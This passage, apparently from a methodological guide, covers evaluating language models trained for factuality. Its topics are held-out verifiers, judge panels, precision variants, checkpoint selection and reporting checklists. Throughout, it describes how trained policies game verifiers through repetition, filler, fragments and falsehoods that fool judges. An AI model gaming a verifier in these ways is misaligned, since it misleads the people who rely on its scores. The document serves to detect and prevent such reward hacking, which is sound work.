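CORE, the method by Jiang and colleagues, removes such repetition before the verdict step. It never keeps two claims when one follows from the other. Among the sets of claims that meet this rule, it chooses the most informative, giving little weight to claims true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists. With CORE, the FActScore of the repetitive biographies fell from 78.0% to 21.9%, while ordinary biographies lost only about four points. CORE would probably keep an informative fact about immigration law, so it needs a separate relevance check to remove filler like that in the Leon Wildes answer.

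Excluding duplicates from the count doesn't necessarily reduce a measured gain. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign on gemma-2b, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, so counting duplicates would have favoured the untrained model.

### What to report beside precision

Each of these patterns shows up in a different additional measure, which the evaluator needs to report for both the trained and the untrained model.

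| Report | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| supported and unsupported claims per answer | very short answers | filler and repetition |
| share of prompts declined, and of answers without claims | precision based on only a few answers | whether declining was justified |
| precision with credit only for relevant claims | filler | relevant claims that the filter wrongly removes |
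| number of distinct claims | repetition and fragments | distinct claims that are off topic |
| helpfulness compared with the untrained model | vague, off-topic or incomplete answers | persuasive falsehoods |

Claim counts help distinguish useful brevity from the kind that makes FAITH's score misleading. Binary RAR removed more than half of the claims from Qwen3-8B's biographies but almost none of the supported ones, whereas FAITH removed nearly all the claims, including the supported ones.

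An evaluator that uses a relevance filter also needs to state whether irrelevant claims count in the denominator. Suppose an answer has ten supported claims, four of them irrelevant, and ten unsupported claims that are all relevant. Its precision is 50% without the filter, 30% if the irrelevant claims still count in the total, and 37.5% if they are removed. Keeping them in the total penalizes filler, while removing them only denies it credit. Checking a sample of the filtered claims by hand can show whether the filter is too strict.

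The helpfulness comparison can be circular too. FactGRPO's training judge was the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, which compared each answer with one it had written itself. A win rate from the same judge could have risen because the policy had learned to match the judge's preferences. Chen and colleagues avoided this by reporting GPT-4o's preferences instead.

But GPT-4o was not fully held out, because its win rates helped determine which reward weights gave the best balance. The main model's 54.4% win rate was the highest of the five settings in the ablation, so it may be slightly too high by chance. To check this, another judge could score the chosen model on new prompts, or people could do a blind comparison of a sample of its answers with the untrained model's.

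## Running an evaluation with a held-out verifier

A team should choose its held-out verifier before training starts. If it chooses after seeing the results, it may pick the verifier that scores its model most favorably, even without meaning to.

### Before training

The held-out verifier must not influence the model at any stage, so the team needs a third verifier during development to set the reward weights and decide when to stop training.

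The training verifier is a poor substitute for a held-out verifier when choosing a checkpoint, because its score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. They also tested a stopping rule that needs no second verifier. They put the grading rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, stopping where the difference was smallest gave a panel score within 0.13% of the best. Factuality prompts usually have no rubric, so the method would need adapting.

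Keeping the held-out verifier fixed includes keeping its prompt fixed. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe a benchmark in which models answer requests using only a supplied document. They tried seven prompts with each of three judges on 402 human-labeled answers. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o accepted between 18% and 98% of the answers the document did not support. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, compared three prompts across 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge ranked first under all three prompts in only four of those combinations.

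Jacovi and colleagues chose each judge's prompt by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers. To measure a gain, I would choose by $s-f$, the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, because it determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the score. The two criteria can favor different prompts. With the chosen prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 89% of supported answers and 45% of unsupported ones, a difference of 44 points. With another prompt, it accepted 78% and 21%, a difference of 57 points. These rates are rough because the test set had only a few dozen unsupported answers.

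The labeled answers used to choose a judge should not come from the test prompts. Plesner and colleagues measured each verifier's agreement on one set of tasks and scored the trained policies on another. The team should also decide in advance how to score missing evidence and answers without claims, what value of $K$ to use, and which checkpoint to report.

### What to change first when money is short

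Ideally, the held-out verifier uses a different judge, different evidence and a different extractor from the training verifier. If the gain persists under all three changes, there is little need to test them separately. If it shrinks, changing one component at a time can show which one the gain depended on.

If I could afford only one change, I would usually replace the judge. The team can reuse the extracted claims and retrieved passages, so it pays only for new verdicts, and any change in the gain must come from the judge. The new judge should be stronger and come from another developer, because changing the developer alone removes only a small part of the shared error. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost just over one cent per call. If checking a claim takes about as much text, judging 25 claims per answer for 300 answers from each of two models would cost about $170.

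If the training verifier searched a fixed collection of documents, as in Binary RAR, finding new evidence should take priority over finding a better judge, because a better judge would still be limited by the gaps in that collection. Once the evidence changes, only the gains can be compared between the two verifiers, not the scores.

A new extractor is usually the last choice, because it changes which claims count and makes score differences hard to interpret. It becomes the first choice if the policy has learned to write fragments, repetitions or misleading sentences that the extractor splits into harmless claims. Reading 50 accepted claims next to the original answers is a quick way to check for this.

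### One strong judge or a panel

FACTS Grounding uses a panel of three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues say they used several models because models tend to favour their own answers. The benchmark averages the percentage of answers that each judge finds fully supported. The same judges also check whether each answer addresses the request, and those that don't are counted as inaccurate.

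A public leaderboard ranks models from many developers, so any single judge would probably belong to the same family as some of them. But a team comparing one trained policy with its base model can choose a judge from another family. Even if the judge did favour the policy's family, both models' scores would rise, and much of the bias would cancel out when the team subtracts one score from the other.

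Panels of judges add less information than their size suggests. At the average error correlation that Kohli measured, three judges are worth about 1.7 independent votes, five are worth about 2.0, and nine add little more. On three sets of language-inference questions, the majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

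But Kohli could identify the best judge only by using human labels, and the best judge was not the same model on every set. A panel protects a team without such labels from choosing a bad judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also found that three judges could do better than one, though a single judge sometimes beat the majority. Its leaderboard uses one judge to save money.

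The score also depends on how a panel combines its judges' verdicts. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Measured gain when true precision rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| average the three scores | 90% | 20% | 7.0 |
| accept if two of three judges accept | 97% | 10% | 8.7 |
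| accept only if all three accept | 73% | 1% | 7.2 |

If all three judges always made the same mistakes, every rule would give the figures in the first row, so a real panel's advantage is smaller than the table shows. The average is a sensible headline score if the team also reports each judge's score separately, so that readers can see whether one judge accounts for the whole gain. Unanimity is useful for getting a lower bound, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues required it for their exploitation rate.

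If the budget covers either three judges or one judge and a human sample, I would choose the one with the human sample, because it can reveal mistakes that all the judges make. But the sample must be large enough to support conclusions about false claims. Two experts reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts for Plesner and colleagues and found no errors, but the overall error rate could still be almost 6%.

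### Scoring the base and trained models together

Both verifiers should score the same answers to the same prompts. The simplest way is to save the answers from the base model and several checkpoints, then score them all in one session after training. Search results change over time, so a verifier that scores the base model in March and the trained model in June may use different evidence for each. Waiting until the end also removes the temptation to use the held-out score to choose a checkpoint.

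Mahmoud and colleagues scored 300 fixed prompts every 25 steps. A smaller project could score only the base model, the final checkpoint and three checkpoints in between. If the verifier fails on a prompt for one model, the team should drop that prompt for every model, as Amatya and colleagues did.

Amatya and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the prompts with replacement and recalculated the difference between the models each time. They also applied Holm's correction, which makes the significance test stricter for multiple comparisons. The same bootstrap can estimate the difference between the gains measured by the two verifiers. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, 300 prompts give a 95% interval of about ±0.03.

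The interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. A second run with another random seed is expensive, but without one it is hard to know whether a late drop in the held-out score would happen again.

### Reading the two curves

In the running example, the training verifier's score rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and a held-out verifier reports 0.52 and 0.60 for the same answers. Suppose the checkpoints in between look like this:

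| Training step | Training verifier | Held-out verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Up to step 200, both scores rise by about the same amount. Either a real improvement or errors shared by the two verifiers could produce this pattern, so the evidence of improvement is weaker the more the verifiers have in common.

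After step 200 the training score rises another five points while the held-out score stays flat. The final drop of 0.01 is too small to interpret, but the widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training verifier. The policy may instead have begun to add true details that the held-out verifier's documents don't cover, or to write longer sentences that the held-out extractor handles badly. To find out, people can check a sample of the claims from step 400 that the training verifier accepted and the held-out verifier rejected. If most are false, the policy has probably found a weakness in the training verifier. Repeating the check at step 0 shows whether such claims have become more common.

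Sometimes the scores from the training verifier and the held-out verifier both rise while human fact-checkers see no change. One explanation is that the policy has learned to produce falsehoods that both verifiers accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained policies with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' answers also fooled the gold judge used as the measure of true quality, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

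The human sample may also be too small. With 300 labeled claims per model, the human estimate of the gain has an interval of about ±0.08, so an estimate of zero would be only weak evidence against a held-out gain of 0.08. And if the raters judged usefulness instead of truth, both verifiers could be right about precision even though the extra true claims add little of use.

If neither score moves, as in the shortened FactGRPO run by Amatya and colleagues, the experiment can't show much about circularity.

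### Why the ratio of the two gains misleads

The training verifier measures a gain of 0.15, and the held-out verifier measures a gain of 0.08, which is 53% as large. We can call that 53% real and the other 47% inflation only if the held-out verifier measures true gains without shrinking or inflating them.

Every verifier has its own scale. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests models for a university policy assistant, three judges ranked the candidates in nearly the same order, but Gemini 3.5 Flash gave higher scores throughout and Qwen3.5 397B gave lower ones. Several combinations of error rates would produce exactly the held-out scores of 0.52 and 0.60:

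| True claims accepted | False claims accepted, before and after | True precision, before and after | True gain | Excess in the reported 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.52, 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 92% | 12%, 12% | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 84% | 20%, 20% | 0.50, 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 92% | 12%, 28% | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |

The second row matches the running example, where true precision rises by 0.10, so a third of the reported gain is excess. In the other rows, the excess is 47%, 17% or 100% of the reported gain, and we can't determine from the two pairs of scores which row is correct.

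The outcome in the last row is unlikely. If the training verifier still accepts 90% of true claims, its false-accept rate would have to rise from 20% to 50% to produce a score of 0.70 without any true gain. That rise would lift the held-out verifier's false-accept rate from 12% to 28% only if the two verifiers' errors on false claims had a correlation of about 0.66. The highest correlation Kohli found between two judges was 0.60, although on a different task.

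Estimating the held-out verifier's error rates requires human labels on both models' answers. A rougher method that needs no labels is to score several untrained models with both verifiers and see how the two scores usually move together. In the running example, $s-f$ is 0.70 for the training verifier before training and 0.80 for the held-out verifier. If these rates apply to other untrained models, a difference of 0.08 between two of them on the held-out verifier should correspond to a difference of 0.07 on the training verifier. The trained policy's difference on the training verifier is 0.15, about twice that. However, Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often accept more errors from stronger models, so even untrained models' scores may not fall on a single line.

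### The case for keeping the familiar metric

Accuracy, as well as comparability with earlier papers, can be a reason to keep reporting the metric used in training. An unfamiliar verifier may not have been checked against human labels, and one with a low $s-f$ could make a good method look ineffective.

Reporting both scores answers the first objection, because readers can use the familiar score to compare with earlier work and the held-out score to judge the gain. The second objection is a reason to test the new verifier on human labels. The old verifier needs the same test once a policy has trained against it.

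Compute is a weaker objection for the final evaluation than for training. Chen and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run their training verifier but only one for the original VeriScore models that produced the final scores. A second verifier requires more compute, but it only has to score a few hundred or a few thousand saved answers. If a paper's abstract reports only one gain, it should be the gain measured by the held-out verifier.

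### How a held-out verifier wears out

A held-out verifier stops being held out once its scores influence the model, most obviously when a team adds it to the reward. A team that sees the training score rise away from the held-out score may want to do this, and the model may improve. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, using a trusted verifier at every tenth training step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a complete collapse required using it at every second step. A team that does this needs another verifier for evaluation, even if the model improves.

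Repeated selection is harder to notice. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good variants and reports the one with the highest held-out score. If each score has a standard error of 0.015, the reported score will be about 0.028 too high on average. In the example above, a team that switched to the step-200 checkpoint because the held-out score peaked there would also be selecting by held-out score.

New prompts remove the part of this error that comes from luck on particular questions, but not the part that comes from falsehoods the held-out verifier accepts. To remove the second part, the team needs a new verifier, and it can use the old one for development.

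Public benchmarks become less reliable in the same two ways, because developers can train on the questions or against the judge. FACTS Grounding has 860 public and 859 private prompts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark to other kinds of task and again keeps some prompts private to limit overfitting. The platform Kaggle runs all the evaluations. Private prompts stop developers from training on the questions, but not from training against the same judge models with the published judging prompts. The new leaderboard's version of FACTS Grounding has improved judges. Replacing judges also defeats any exploits that worked only on the old ones, but every model must then be scored again before its results can be compared.

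Looking at a held-out score harms the evaluation only if the team acts on it, so the team should log each use of the score and any decision that followed.

### What a reviewer can ask for

Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies of this kind report the evaluation grader separately, give the verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and show a trusted score beside the training reward. The table below adapts their list to factuality training.

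| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifiers | model version, prompt, extractor and evidence source for training, development and evaluation |
| Overlap | the components that each evaluation verifier shares with the training verifier |
| Use of the held-out verifier | when the team chose it, how often it was run, and which decisions its scores influenced |
| Checkpoint | the rule for choosing it, and the scores of the final checkpoint if that is a different one |
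| Scores | base and trained models under both verifiers, on the same prompts, with an interval for each gain |
| Curves | both scores at several checkpoints |
| Error rates | true-accept and false-accept rates for each model's answers, with the number of human labels |
| Other measures | claim counts, declined prompts, relevance and helpfulness |
| Variation | the number of training runs and how much their results differ |
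| Data | saved answers, extracted claims, evidence and verdicts |
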